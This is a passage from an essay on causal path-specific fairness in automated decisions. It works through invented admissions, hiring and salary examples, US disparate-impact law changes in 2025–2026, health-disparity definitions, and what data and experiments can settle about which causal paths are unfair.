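
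$$\mathbb{P}(R \mid do(P = p)) = \mathbb{P}(R \mid do(P = p'))$$

for every pair of values $p$ and $p'$. The expression $do(P = p)$ means that we set $P$ to $p$ ourselves and cut the arrows that normally lead into it. A program could therefore read applicants' schools and still pass, provided that changing the school alone never changed the prediction.

The skeptic's rule can match several familiar positions, depending on which variables the modeller labels as resolving. If there are none, the rule forbids every path, as counterfactual fairness does by default. If the modeller labels only the true outcome as resolving, sex may affect a prediction only through what actually happens to people, so a bank could charge women more if they did default more often. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that it is generally impossible to tell from recorded data alone whether a program breaks the rule,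 even after the modeller has chosen the resolving variables.

### Two departments, and two answers

Once the labels are in place, it might seem that the size of the unfair effect is a matter of arithmetic. The following invented university shows that a further choice remains. A selective department admits 20 per cent of the men who apply and 10 per cent of the women. Another department admits 60 per cent of both. Of the women, 80 per cent apply to the selective department, and of the men, 20 per cent. The university's overall rates are

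$$\text{women: } 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 60 = 20\%, \qquad \text{men: } 0.2 \times 20 + 0.8 \times 60 = 52\%.$$

If the path through department choice is unfair, both paths from sex to admission are unfair, and so is the whole 32-point gap. If that path is fair, only the direct effect is unfair. We find the direct effect by combining the application pattern of one sex with the admission rates of the other.

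| | At women's admission rates | At men's admission rates |
|---|---|---|
| With women's application pattern | 20% | 28% |
| With men's application pattern | 50% | 52% |

Each row keeps the application pattern the same and changes only how the departments treat people, so the difference across a row is a direct effect. It is 8 points in the first row and 2 in the second. Similarly, the difference down a column is the effect of department choice, which is 30 points at women's admission rates and 24 at men's.

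In symbols, with $D$ for department and $Y = 1$ for admission, the direct effect of changing from woman to man is

$$\sum_d \big[P(Y{=}1 \mid \text{man}, d) - P(Y{=}1 \mid \text{woman}, d)\big]\, P(d \mid \text{woman}) = 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8.$$

For the change from man to woman, we swap "man" and "woman" throughout and get −2. As with the Berkeley figures, we assume that nothing unrecorded influences both department and admission.

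Sex makes a difference only in the selective department, where being a woman puts an applicant at a 10-point disadvantage. Most women apply there and most men don't, so treating women as men would help women more, on average, than treating men as women would hurt men.

Weinberger (2022), in *Path-Specific Discrimination*, concludes from cases like this that a path's "contribution" is ambiguous. A path-specific effect is the result of letting a particular change in the attribute travel along some paths and not others. A change from black to white can have an effect of a different size than a change from white to black. In our example, we can't say how many of the 32 points the direct path contributed until we specify which change we mean.

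We can't treat the direct and indirect effects as separate shares of the gap, because they don't add up to it. For the change from woman to man, the direct effect is 8 and the indirect effect is 30, which add up to 38, more than the gap of 32. For the change from man to woman, the sizes are 2 and 24, which add up to only 26. To get 32, we have to combine the direct effect of one change with the indirect effect of the other, as $8 + 24$ or $2 + 30$. Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, explains that this happens whenever the attribute and the mediator interact, meaning that the direct influence of one depends on the value of the other. If being a woman lowered the outcome by 10 points in both departments, the direct effect would be 10 in either direction, and the direct and indirect effects of each change would add up to the gap.

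For the change from woman to man, he calls the 8 points the *sufficient* direct effect, because the change would produce them through the direct path alone. He calls the 2 points the *necessary* direct effect, because men would lose them if the departments treated men as women while men went on applying where they do now.

The university could also end the direct effect in several ways. Each would make the departments treat men and women alike, but they would narrow the 32-point gap by different amounts. If the selective department raised the women's rate to 20 per cent, the overall gap would fall to 24 points. If it lowered the men's rate to 10 per cent, the gap would be 30. If it had a fixed number of places, and as many men as women applied to the university, it would have to admit about 12 per cent of each sex, and the gap would be 28.8.

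The larger of these figures may suit a lawsuit better. Pearl's example starts from men and asks how many fewer men employers would hire if they treated men's applications as women's. For the university, this gives 2. But a woman who sues will ask what would have happened to her own application if the department had treated her as a man, and the average answer for women is 8. The court's question also starts from the employee who has complained. Because the larger figure starts from women, it also seems the better measure of how much the departments' treatment harmed them, but it would mislead an official who wanted to know how far the gap would shrink once the treatment stopped.

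Designers face this choice too. Chiappa and Gillam pick one value of the attribute as a baseline and correct everyone else's record to match it. With the college's equations, it doesn't matter which sex they pick, because adding 5 points to every woman's score ranks applicants in the same order as taking 5 points from every man's. With an interaction like the university's, the choice of baseline can change the size of the correction.

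### Does discrimination attach to paths or to effects?

Weinberger also asks whether discrimination is linked to paths or to path-specific effects, a question he thinks others have neglected. The distinction matters when effects along a path cancel out on average. Suppose the university's less selective department tries to make up for the other one by admitting every woman who applies. With women's application pattern, the overall rate is now $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 100 = 28$ per cent at women's admission rates and also 28 per cent at men's, so the average direct effect of changing from woman to man is zero. A designer who only had to keep that average near zero, as in Nabi and Shpitser's method, would find nothing to correct.

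The selective department still admits women at half the rate of men. A woman it rejected because of her sex has the same complaint as before, even if a different department admitted another woman. This is a good reason to link discrimination to the path. On that view, the university discriminates against women in one department and against men in the other, and the two don't cancel out. Measuring the effect in the other direction would also have revealed the problem, because with men's application pattern, the women's admission rates would give an overall rate of 82 per cent and the men's would give 52 per cent.

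However, a path is either present or absent. The arrow from sex to admission is the same whether being a woman lowers an applicant's score by a tenth of a point, lowers it by ten points, or raises it. A court setting compensation needs to know the size of the effect, and so does a university deciding which department to reform first. It seems reasonable to use the path to decide whether there is discrimination and the effect to decide how serious it is, but whoever measures the effect must still choose the direction of comparison and whose effects to average.

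Weinberger (2024) concludes in *Discrimination Through the Lens of Philosophy of Science* that deciding whether to measure discrimination by path-specific effects, and by which ones, calls for "sustained philosophical analysis". This choice matters most where the attribute and the mediator interact strongly. At the invented university, it changes the unfair part of the gap from 8 points to 2, while relabelling department choice as unfair raises that part to 32.

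## Reasons given for accepting or rejecting a path

People who call a causal path fair or unfair usually have a reason that also applies to other paths. If we state that reason as a general premise, we can test it on cases its supporters may not have considered. The cases below are department choice at Berkeley, a criminal record made longer because police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, an income made lower because employers discriminated, and a career break for childcare.

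### Choice and control

A common premise is that a path is fair if it runs through something the person controls. Kusner and colleagues rely on it in a simplified version of the Berkeley admissions case, in which sex affects admission only through the choice of department. They judge women's higher rejection rate acceptable if that choice is "under the control of the applicant", because "free-will overrides" whatever cultural conditions led women to apply to more competitive courses. They add that one could then claim that sex isn't a protected attribute in this setting. One can therefore express the same judgement by labelling the path fair or by removing sex from the list of protected attributes.

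The usual objection is that unjust expectations shape choices. A girl whose teachers tell her that physics is for boys may grow up wanting to study English, and she will sincerely describe English as her own choice. Philosophers call wishes that people have adapted to unfair prospects *adaptive preferences*. But if we discount every choice that upbringing has influenced, we will discount nearly all choices, including men's. A college that overrode women's stated wishes on these grounds would also be telling them that they don't know what they want.

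Chiappa and Isaac suggest that whether a path is fair depends on whose responsibility is in question. Rejecting more women because of the departments they chose could be fair with respect to the college's responsibility, but unfair with respect to society's if women had faced open or hidden discouragement. Both judgements can be true, since schools and parents may have done wrong even if the college did not. The admissions program must still accept or reject each woman, however, and its designers can know that society is to blame without knowing whether the college should make up for it.

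People can also control a choice without controlling its consequences. A woman who applies to English, for example, does not decide how many places the university funds there. Chiappa and Isaac note that if a college lowered admission rates in the departments women favoured, the arrow from department to admission would be unfair. The women would have chosen as freely as before, so anyone who accepts this path because applicants choose their department must also assume that the university has attached fair consequences to each option.

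Criminal records show another gap in the premise. Suppose that 10 per cent of people in each of two groups carry illegal drugs, and that police randomly search 40 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other. Then 4 per cent of the first group and 1 per cent of the second will get a record. Everyone with a record chose to carry drugs, but the difference between the groups comes entirely from the search rates. People can therefore control a variable without controlling how the attribute influences it. Kusner and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their condition concerns the mechanism leading from sex to department, not just the department. But an applicant controls only her own application, not the tendency of women to apply to crowded departments.

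In *Equality of Opportunity* (1998), the economist John Roemer divides the causes of a person's success into *circumstances*, for which society doesn't hold the person responsible, and *effort*, for which it does. People with the same circumstances form a *type*. Because circumstances also affect how hard people try, Roemer measures effort by a person's rank within their own type. Suppose steelworkers who smoke typically do so for thirty years and professors for ten. By this measure, a steelworker who has smoked for thirty years and a professor who has smoked for ten have shown the same degree of responsibility, because each is typical of their type.

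We can apply this to Berkeley by treating sex as a circumstance and ranking the six largest departments by how easy they were to enter. A woman who applied to department C chose an easier department than about 60 per cent of the women did. Men with the same rank among men applied to A or B, which were much easier to enter than C. On this measure she was as prudent as those men, so the gap between their chances is due to circumstance. Kusner and colleagues also start from the idea that people should answer for what they control, but they reach the opposite verdict on the path through department.

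Roemer leaves each society to decide through its politics which influences on a person count as circumstances rather than effort, and his method then calculates what equal opportunity requires given that list of circumstances. Psychologists can inform the list by measuring how strongly teachers' expectations affect pupils' choices, but they can't measure how strong an influence must be before a person is no longer responsible for the result. Citizens who accept the same studies may therefore still draw up different lists.

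### Relevance to the task

Employers and lenders more often appeal to the premise that *a path is fair if it runs through something that matters for the task*. American law contains a version of it. As JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts, the Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) that an employment practice can be illegal if it disproportionately excludes minority candidates, whatever the employer intended. The power company had required a high-school diploma or good test scores for its better jobs, without showing that either helped anyone do the work. Lawyers call this kind of liability *disparate impact*, as opposed to *disparate treatment*, in which an employer treats people differently because of a protected attribute. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination.

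An employer can defend a practice that excludes more of one group by showing that it is, in the statute's words, "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". National Law Review's *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act* (2026) describes a similar three-step test in housing law. The challenger first shows that a practice has a discriminatory effect. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary for a substantial and legitimate interest. The challenger can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest. So whether a path is acceptable under this test depends partly on what else the defendant could have done.

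Plečko and Bareinboim, in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, turn business necessity into a formal requirement. The designer gives each causal path a 1 if business necessity covers it and a 0 if not. Let $C_i(A, \hat{Y})$ be the effect of the protected attribute on the prediction along path $i$, and $C_i(A, Y)$ its effect on the real outcome along the same path. A fair prediction must then satisfy

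$$C_i(A, \hat{Y}) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if path } i \text{ has a 0,} \\ C_i(A, Y) & \text{if path } i \text{ has a 1.} \end{cases}$$

Limiting effects along fair paths is new, since earlier path-specific methods set no such limit. Suppose women's longer career breaks lower their average output by 2 points, but a hiring program lowers their predicted output by 5 points through the same path. Even if business necessity justifies the career-break path, the limit allows only 2 of the 5 points.

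If every path has a 0, Plečko and Bareinboim's rule leads to demographic parity, or equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. If every path has a 1, it leads to *predictive parity*, where people with the same prediction have the same chance of the outcome whatever their group. No predictor can satisfy both unless the outcome is unrelated to the attribute, and researchers have often treated this as a dilemma. Plečko and Bareinboim regard the two criteria as the ends of a range, and the designer's choice of 0s and 1s determines where a predictor falls between them.

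Relevance also depends on which outcome we choose. If $Y$ stands for managers' ratings, and managers mark down women who return from a career break, the rule requires the program to copy their prejudice wherever the path has a 1. Criminal records have the same problem. Chiappa and Isaac point out that heavy policing of a neighbourhood affects both the number of a defendant's earlier arrests and the chance of a new one, which is partly why earlier arrests predict re-arrest. In the data behind the debate over the COMPAS risk-assessment software, 52 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants counted as reoffenders. Chiappa and Isaac argue that such figures don't reflect the true difference in offending.

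Past discrimination does not change whether a variable is relevant to a lending decision. A low income makes a loan harder to repay whether it results from a prejudiced employer or a preference for short hours. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, count a variable as a legitimate financial feature only if it reflects ability to repay, is legally permissible and is not a strong proxy for a protected attribute. Income and length of employment typically qualify, so a career break can count against an applicant. Postcode does not qualify, because redlining has tied it to race.

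Discrimination by employers has also tied income to race, so a critic could ask why only the postcode is excluded. One answer is that income predicts repayment better than postcode does and race less well. These are differences of degree, so someone has to decide how strong a proxy for race a variable can be before its relevance to repayment no longer justifies using it. Popoola and Sheppard leave the list to "domain expertise and regulatory guidance". Plečko and Bareinboim similarly expect social consensus and legal requirements to determine which paths business necessity covers.

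### What happened when the law changed

American regulators changed much of that guidance in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule removing this liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as National Law Review's *CFPB Issues New Fair Lending Rule on Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2026) reports. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

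Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that the rule doesn't affect the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under that Act, which covers loans secured on homes. The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its own disparate-impact regulations and leave the test to the courts. For now, a lender whose use of income excludes more black applicants may have to justify the practice under federal law if the loan is for a house but not, under the new rule, if it is for a car, even though the causal path from race through income to the decision is the same.

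In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment were unconstitutional, because they could make employers liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. It argued that this pressured employers to discriminate by race. The worry is reasonable, because a firm that fears a lawsuit over a gap in its hiring figures may close the gap by favouring some applicants because of their race. According to Mondaq's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026), the opinion would still allow unequal effects to serve as evidence of intentional discrimination. In the following weeks, the transport and labour departments removed disparate impact from their own discrimination rules.

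The opinion also presumes that ordinary hiring tools, including aptitude tests and background checks, are job-related. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that challengers would have to prove causation and identify an equally effective alternative with less impact. Guidelines in force since 1978 set out how employers can show that a hiring tool is job-related. The department has moved from something like the skeptic default towards the benevolent one, in the terms Kilbertus and colleagues use for unexamined paths.

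In 2012 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, warned employers that broad bans on applicants with criminal records could exclude disproportionate numbers of black and Hispanic people because of disparities in arrests and imprisonment. It advised employers to consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involved, and to remember that an arrest alone doesn't establish a crime, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026). The EEOC withdrew the guidance with immediate effect in October 2026, but noted that employers could keep any lawful practices they had adopted in response.

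None of this repealed Title VII's disparate-impact provisions. Applicants can still sue under them, and the Justice Department's opinion isn't a court ruling. Courts may also undo the credit rule. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) describes a challenge by fair-housing groups and other plaintiffs in which the parties will file arguments until January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed another challenge on 29 October. In a separate case, a federal appeals court let a disparate-impact suit involving a credit union go ahead.

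*Can Public Schools Try to Boost Diversity?* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court has agreed to hear a challenge by Asian-American parents to admissions at selective schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. Lawsuits of this kind concern the path through income because they accuse school districts of using family income or neighbourhood as a proxy for race to make their intake more diverse. The Court will decide whether the challengers must show that the policy harmed their group overall, relative to its share of applicants. Appeals courts in Boston and Richmond have required this, while those in New York and Philadelphia have not.

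The agencies defended these changes by citing the Constitution and the limits of their statutory powers. These reasons don't depend on new findings about how people with criminal records perform at work or how borrowers repay loans. A designer who had taken the 0s and 1s for a car-loan program from federal regulation would have had to reconsider them on 21 July 2026, even though the data and causal graph hadn't changed. Firms need to know what the law requires, and legal arguments often contain good moral ones. But a path doesn't become fair because a regulator stops objecting to it, so a designer who wants to know whether it is fair needs a reason that doesn't depend on the regulator's current position.

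### Clean origins

On a third view, *a path is unfair if an earlier injustice produced it*. In *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024) examine this idea in criminal trials, which they treat as a way of classifying defendants as guilty or not guilty. They imagine a court that accepts a defendant's low income and childhood exposure to violence as supporting evidence of guilt, because both predict crime. Discrimination in hiring has lowered the incomes of minority families, and segregation and underinvestment have exposed them to more violence. An innocent minority defendant might be convicted partly for being poor, and would probably have been less poor if they had belonged to the majority.

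Di Bello and colleagues think that people who design decision systems with lasting effects on people's lives must take the wider society into account, though they see some merit in the objection that the injustice lies in society and the court only responds to the result. The same reasoning would exclude a record lengthened by biased policing, and department choice if discouragement explains why women apply where they do.

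Di Bello and colleagues then consider a racial difference in income that has no unjust origin. Suppose people of a certain race decide, for cultural reasons that are part of their racial identity, to stay out of the "rat race" and live modestly. Their incomes are lower, but nobody has wronged them. If an unjust origin were the only objection to using income as evidence, courts could use it against these people. Di Bello and colleagues answer that this "does not obviously follow" and find the test of origins too permissive. An innocent person who lives modestly would still face a greater risk of conviction because of something unrelated to the crime.

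This seems right for trials, but loans may be different. A bank that lends less to people who have chosen to earn less is responding to how much they can repay, and many people would accept that. So an unjust origin may be a reason to reject a path, even though a just origin may not be enough to accept one.

The principle that Di Bello and colleagues prefer, *causal equal protection*, concerns the risk of error. Let $C = 1$ mean conviction and $Y = 0$ innocence. They require that

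$$P(C{=}1 \mid do(A{=}1), do(Y{=}0)) = P(C{=}1 \mid do(A{=}0), do(Y{=}0)).$$

The equation treats everyone as innocent and tests whether changing the protected attribute changes the chance of conviction. This excludes any influence that runs through what the defendant actually did. If poverty caused by discrimination leads someone to commit a burglary, the court may rely on the footprints he left. The discrimination remains wrong, but Di Bello and colleagues treat it as a matter for social policy, not as unfairness in the trial. They therefore accept a path with an unjust origin as long as it passes through guilt.

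One reason not to demand only equal rates of wrongful conviction is that the rates can differ by accident. In an example adapted from the philosopher Brian Hedden, one room contains ten people with a 90 per cent chance of being guilty and ten with a 10 per cent chance, while another contains ten people at 60 per cent and ten at 40. If a perfectly informed court convicts everyone above 50 per cent, it will convict one of the ten innocent people in the first room and four of the ten in the second. Nobody has a complaint about their room, since moving to the other would not have changed their verdict. Rates may also be equal despite a jury's prejudice against black defendants, if prosecutors also bring many weak cases against black people and so add clearly innocent defendants to the total.

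Causal equal protection can require a court to take race into account. Segregation may mean that innocent black people live closer to high-crime areas, so honest witnesses see them near crime scenes more often. Banning eyewitness evidence would be excessive, so Di Bello and colleagues propose that courts give such testimony less weight against black defendants, which would cancel out the influence of race through segregation. They count only the total influence of race along all the paths that don't run through guilt. But, as with departments whose opposite biases cancel out on average, a bias that helps someone else does nothing for an innocent person convicted because of the other bias.

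Di Bello and colleagues leave open whether the principle extends beyond trials. If we apply it to Berkeley admissions, with $Y$ standing for being well qualified, it counts against the path through department, because an equally qualified woman is more likely to be rejected because of where women tend to apply. In hiring, it would let a career break count only to the extent that the break had affected the applicant's ability. In any setting, someone must also choose which characteristics $A$ may stand for, which they call a decision for "normative considerations and matters of policy".

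Clean origins is also hard to apply in practice because most paths have mixed histories. Discrimination may explain part of a gap in income, while differences in age or hours explain the rest. Chiappa and Isaac mention that a path can be only partly fair, but do not address that case. A designer could in principle remove only the unjust part, using path-specific fairness techniques, but would have to decide how far back to look. An economist might trace a gap to last year's hiring decisions, a school system of the 1970s or slavery, and each earlier starting point would make a larger share of the gap count as unjust.

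### Stating the judgement openly: health research

Researchers who study differences in medical care also have to decide which causes of a difference are acceptable, and some include that decision in their definition of a disparity. In *Unequal Treatment* (2003), the US Institute of Medicine defined a disparity as a racial or ethnic difference in the quality of care that isn't due to "access-related factors or clinical needs, preferences, and appropriateness of intervention". Under this definition, if white patients receive more heart surgery only because more of them have the relevant disease, the difference is not a disparity.

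The size of a reported disparity can depend heavily on what researchers adjust for. Suppose the share of depressed people who receive treatment is 20 percentage points higher among white patients than among black patients. Severity of illness accounts for 5 points, income and insurance account for 9, and nothing the researchers recorded explains the other 6. Adjusting only for severity leaves a disparity of 15 points, and adjusting for income and insurance as well leaves 6. The Institute of Medicine's definition, as worded, excludes differences due to access, which suggests the 6-point figure. Thomas McGuire and colleagues (2006), in *Implementing the Institute of Medicine Definition of Disparities*, read the definition as excusing only differences that health or preferences justify, which would give 15 points.

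Naihua Duan and colleagues (2008), in *Disparities in Defining Disparities*, call the variables that may justify a difference *allowable* and those that contribute to a disparity *non-allowable*. They show that the direction of influence between these variables also matters. If poor health lowers income, researchers can compare people in equal health and let their incomes differ as they actually do. If low income damages health, the same comparison can describe patients who hardly exist, such as a very poor group with the health of a rich one. They therefore propose a separate measure for each situation and prove that the two can differ by any amount. They warn that researchers usually can't tell from the data which situation applies.

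In *Meaningful Causal Decompositions in Health Equity Research*, John Jackson (2021) distinguishes adjusting for a variable from accepting differences due to it. Researchers may need to include income in their calculations to estimate a causal effect correctly, but they can do so without regarding differences due to income as acceptable. He asks them to state which variables are allowable when measuring a disparity and which are allowable when imagining an intervention to reduce it, because both choices express value judgements about equity.

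This openness lets readers who disagree move a variable to the other list and see how the result changes, but it doesn't settle where the variable belongs. For example, patients' preferences are allowable under the Institute's definition, but a patient may decline surgery because doctors treated her parents badly. Her refusal raises the same question as the choice of department at Berkeley. Researchers studying bail or hiring could likewise declare whether criminal records and career breaks are allowable, but they would still have to defend their decision on the basis of choice, relevance or origins.

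### When the principles conflict

These principles can lead to different conclusions about a career break. Suppose an engineer leaves work for four years to look after her children. She and her husband agree that she should stop because he earns more, and he earns more because their employers pay men better. When she applies for a new job, an accurate test shows that she works 10 per cent more slowly than before and will need a year to catch up. The employer can hire her or a man who had the same experience and took no break.

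The path from sex through the break to the decision is fair if control is enough, because she chose to take the break. It is also fair if relevance is enough, provided the employer counts no more than the real loss of speed. It is unfair if clean origins are necessary, because unequal pay led to the break. The table gives the verdicts for other versions of the facts.

| Does she work more slowly? | Did unequal pay lead to the break? | Choice | Relevance | Clean origins |
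|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Yes | No | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| No | Yes | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| No | No | Accept | Reject | Accept |

A factual finding can end the disagreement. If the couple had been equally paid and had tossed a coin to decide who took the break, all three principles would allow the employer to count it. The column for choice never changes, because the simple premise depends only on whether the decision was hers. A supporter of that premise might reconsider after learning how much pressure she was under. But they would then be using a stricter idea of control, which would need its own defense.

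More evidence doesn't help with the first row, because everyone already agrees about her speed, her pay and her reasons. The employer has to decide whether a real loss of speed matters more than the injustice that led to it. Economists could estimate how many women would return to work under each rule and what it would cost firms, but those estimates would decide the matter only for people who think that good effects should take priority over fairness, or that a rule is fair if it has good effects.

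Part of the conflict is about who should bear the burden of an injustice that neither the engineer nor the new employer committed. If the employer counts the break, the unequal pay harms the engineer a second time, and if it doesn't, the employer bears the cost of the slow year. A government could cover that cost, much as Silva suggests public funds could share the risk of lending to people who face prejudice. The employer would then have no financial reason to count the break and would no longer have to choose between the principles, though someone would still have to persuade taxpayers that they should pay.

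## What data, accuracy and surveys can settle

Everyone in the engineer's case knew why she had stopped work and how fast she now worked. Designers usually have only records, which can leave it unclear which causal paths exist. Yet many popular fairness tests are *observational criteria*, meaning they are computed only from the joint distribution of the recorded variables, or how often each combination of values occurs. Examples include demographic parity and *equalised odds*, which requires that predictions not depend on group among people with the same true outcome.

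Kilbertus and colleagues proved that no observational criterion can in general detect unresolved discrimination, in which the protected attribute's influence bypasses every resolving variable. The theorem treats the choice of resolving variables as fixed, so the obstacle is purely factual. The result holds even for the most accurate predictor possible.

### Two causal stories behind the same records

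The proof consists of two causal models that produce identical data. Kilbertus and colleagues give only the equations, so I illustrate them with an invented example. A firm records each employee's group ($A$, 1 or −1, with half the staff in each), training ($X_1$), supervisor's rating ($X_2$) and performance ($Y$, 1 for good and −1 for poor). The firm treats training as a resolving variable.

In the first story, training makes people good at their jobs. Supervisors expect more of group 1, so they give its members a lower rating for the same training:

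$$P(Y = 1) = \sigma(2X_1), \qquad X_2 = X_1 - A.$$

The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability.

In the second story, group affects performance by another route, perhaps because colleagues help only members of group 1. Good performance raises the rating, and the firm hands out training as a reward, with a bonus for group 1:

$$P(Y = 1) = \sigma(2A), \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise}, \qquad X_1 = X_2 + A.$$

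About 88 per cent of group 1 and 12 per cent of the other group then perform well. If each group's training is distributed the same way in both stories, the two stories produce the same records. For example, in both stories an employee with $X_1 = 1$ has an 88 per cent chance of performing well, whichever group they belong to.

| | First story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| Main causal chain | Group → training → performance | Group → performance → rating → training |
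| Inputs to the best predictor | Training | Group and rating |
| Does every path from group to the prediction pass through training? | Yes | No |

The best predictor in the second story adds group and rating. The sum equals training, so every employee gets the same score as in the first story. But only the second predictor shows unresolved discrimination. Any observational criterion must classify both predictors the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them.

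An auditor cannot always tell whether a program is acceptable from the columns it reads. Suppose it reads only the supervisor's rating, and the firm treats performance as the resolving variable. In the first story, the program is unacceptable because the supervisors' higher expectations of group 1 affect the rating directly. In the second, it is acceptable because group affects the rating only through performance. The rating satisfies equalised odds in both stories, so an auditor who relied on that test would approve the program even when the supervisors are biased.

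Data can often settle more than these two stories suggest. Researchers who infer causal graphs from data usually assume *faithfulness*, meaning that every statistical independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from influences that happen to cancel. Both stories violate this assumption. In the first, an arrow runs from group to rating, yet rating is independent of group among people with the same performance, because the influences cancel exactly. A researcher who assumed faithfulness would reject both stories and could generally narrow the possible graphs to those that imply the same independences.

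Kilbertus and colleagues argue that exact balance, which would be a strange coincidence in nature, is unsurprising here because designers create it on purpose when they tune a predictor to cancel an unwanted influence. Other evidence can help, such as dates in the firm's files. If they showed that most people were trained before anyone rated them, the second story would be false.

### What experiments leave open

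Experiments can reveal causes that records can't, but they don't provide everything needed to assess counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues warn that structural equations are generally untestable. This is true even when researchers have intervened on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results.

Suppose researchers put a man's or a woman's name at random on student essays, and half the essays pass under each name. Let $U$ be an unobserved feature of each essay and its marker, equally likely to be 0 or 1. In one model, an essay passes if $U = 1$, whatever the name. In another, it passes if $U = 1$ under a man's name and if $U = 0$ under a woman's. Both models predict a pass rate of one half for each name, but changing the name would reverse every result in the second model and none in the first. The experiment can't distinguish them, because each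 essay was marked only once. Marking each essay again under the other name would help only if the marker had forgotten the essay and nothing else had changed.

Kusner and colleagues conclude that designers should treat the untestable parts of a causal model as conjectures, and revise them if someone measures a previously hidden variable. They also point to a method for making a predictor approximately fair under several competing models at once.

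### Ranges instead of single figures

Another response, when the data can't determine a causal effect, is to report a range of values that fit the data. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a method for calculating this range. The method first searches for causal graphs compatible with the data, and the user removes any that conflict with background knowledge. For each remaining graph, it samples thousands of versions of the structural equations and unobserved factors that could have produced the data, calculates the effect in each version, and reports the range containing 95 per cent of the results.

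This is feasible because Rho and colleagues prove that an unobserved factor needs only a limited number of values. With four yes-or-no variables, 17 values are enough to represent any model. In a test with 50,000 simulated records, the ranges contained the true effects. However, more records won't always narrow a range, and when the data can't distinguish between versions, the 95 per cent figure depends on how likely the user considered each version beforehand.

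Rho and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS risk scores. African American defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. The team attributes all of that gap, with a range of 23 to 28 points, to *spurious* influence, meaning that race and the score share a cause but race doesn't affect the score. They estimate no direct or indirect effect of race, but only because the graph they settled on has no causal path from race to the score. They accept that a different search method could have produced a different graph.

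For age, they considered two ways of labelling the paths. If only the direct path from age to the score is unfair, the unfair effect of being over 30 instead of under 30 lies between −0.4 and +10 points. If instead only the path through earlier offences is unfair, the effect lies between +5 and +24 points. Another of their estimates of the direct effect ranges from −24 points to about zero, so these figures need caution. Better data might resolve that conflict and narrow both ranges, but an auditor would still have to decide which range measures unfairness.

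### Complete causal knowledge

Suppose dated records and perfect experiments removed all these uncertainties and showed that group affects performance only through training, as in the first story. Two managers could agree on every equation, and on what would have happened to each employee had they belonged to the other group, and still disagree about whether to treat training as a resolving variable. One does so because training makes people better at their jobs, while the other refuses because the firm gave group 1 more of it.

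Whether training is a resolving variable depends on what the modeller accepts. The managers disagree about that, and the equations can't settle it. Evidence might still settle it indirectly, if predictive accuracy, a policy's consequences or public opinion could replace the managers' judgement.

### What a path is worth to a predictor

A designer could try to keep the paths that make predictions much more accurate and remove the rest. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, provide the measurements this would require. Let $S$ be a set of removed effects and $\hat{Y}^S$ the most accurate predictor without them. The *path-specific excess loss* of going from $S$ to a larger set $S'$ is the resulting increase in average error:

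$$\text{PSEL}(S \to S') = \mathbb{E}[L(\hat{Y}^{S'}, Y)] - \mathbb{E}[L(\hat{Y}^{S}, Y)],$$

where $L$ measures the error of a single prediction.

An invented example, with salaries in thousands of pounds, shows how it works. Half the staff are men, who average two more years of experience than the women. Each year of experience adds 1 to a salary, and being a man adds 2 directly. Within each sex, experience and the unpredictable part of salary each have a variance of 1.

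| Paths from sex that the predictor keeps | Predicted gap between men and women | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 1 |
| Only through experience | 2 | 2 |
| Only the direct path | 2 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 6 |

Removing the direct path first increases the error by 1, but removing it second increases the error by 3. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore average over all orders, which gives an average increase of 2 for the direct path and 3 for the path through experience. They then divide the average reduction in the gap by the average increase in error. In this example, removing the direct path narrows the gap by 1 for each unit of added error, and removing the path through experience narrows it by two thirds.

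They applied the method to three real datasets and imagined a team choosing a predictor for each. In the data on American government employees' salaries, removing the indirect effect of sex reduced accuracy the most. Removing the direct effect reduced accuracy less and gave the largest gain in equality relative to the accuracy lost, so the team removed only the direct effect.

For the other two datasets, they measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffends, or defaults on a payment, above a randomly chosen person who doesn't.

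| Data and attribute | Effect removed | Loss of AUROC | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | Direct | Negligible | Small |
| COMPAS, race | Indirect | About 12% | 5% |
| COMPAS, race | Spurious | About 6% | 3% |
| Credit, sex | Indirect | About 5% | 1.5% |
| Credit, sex | Direct or spurious | Not clearly different from zero | Not clearly different from zero |

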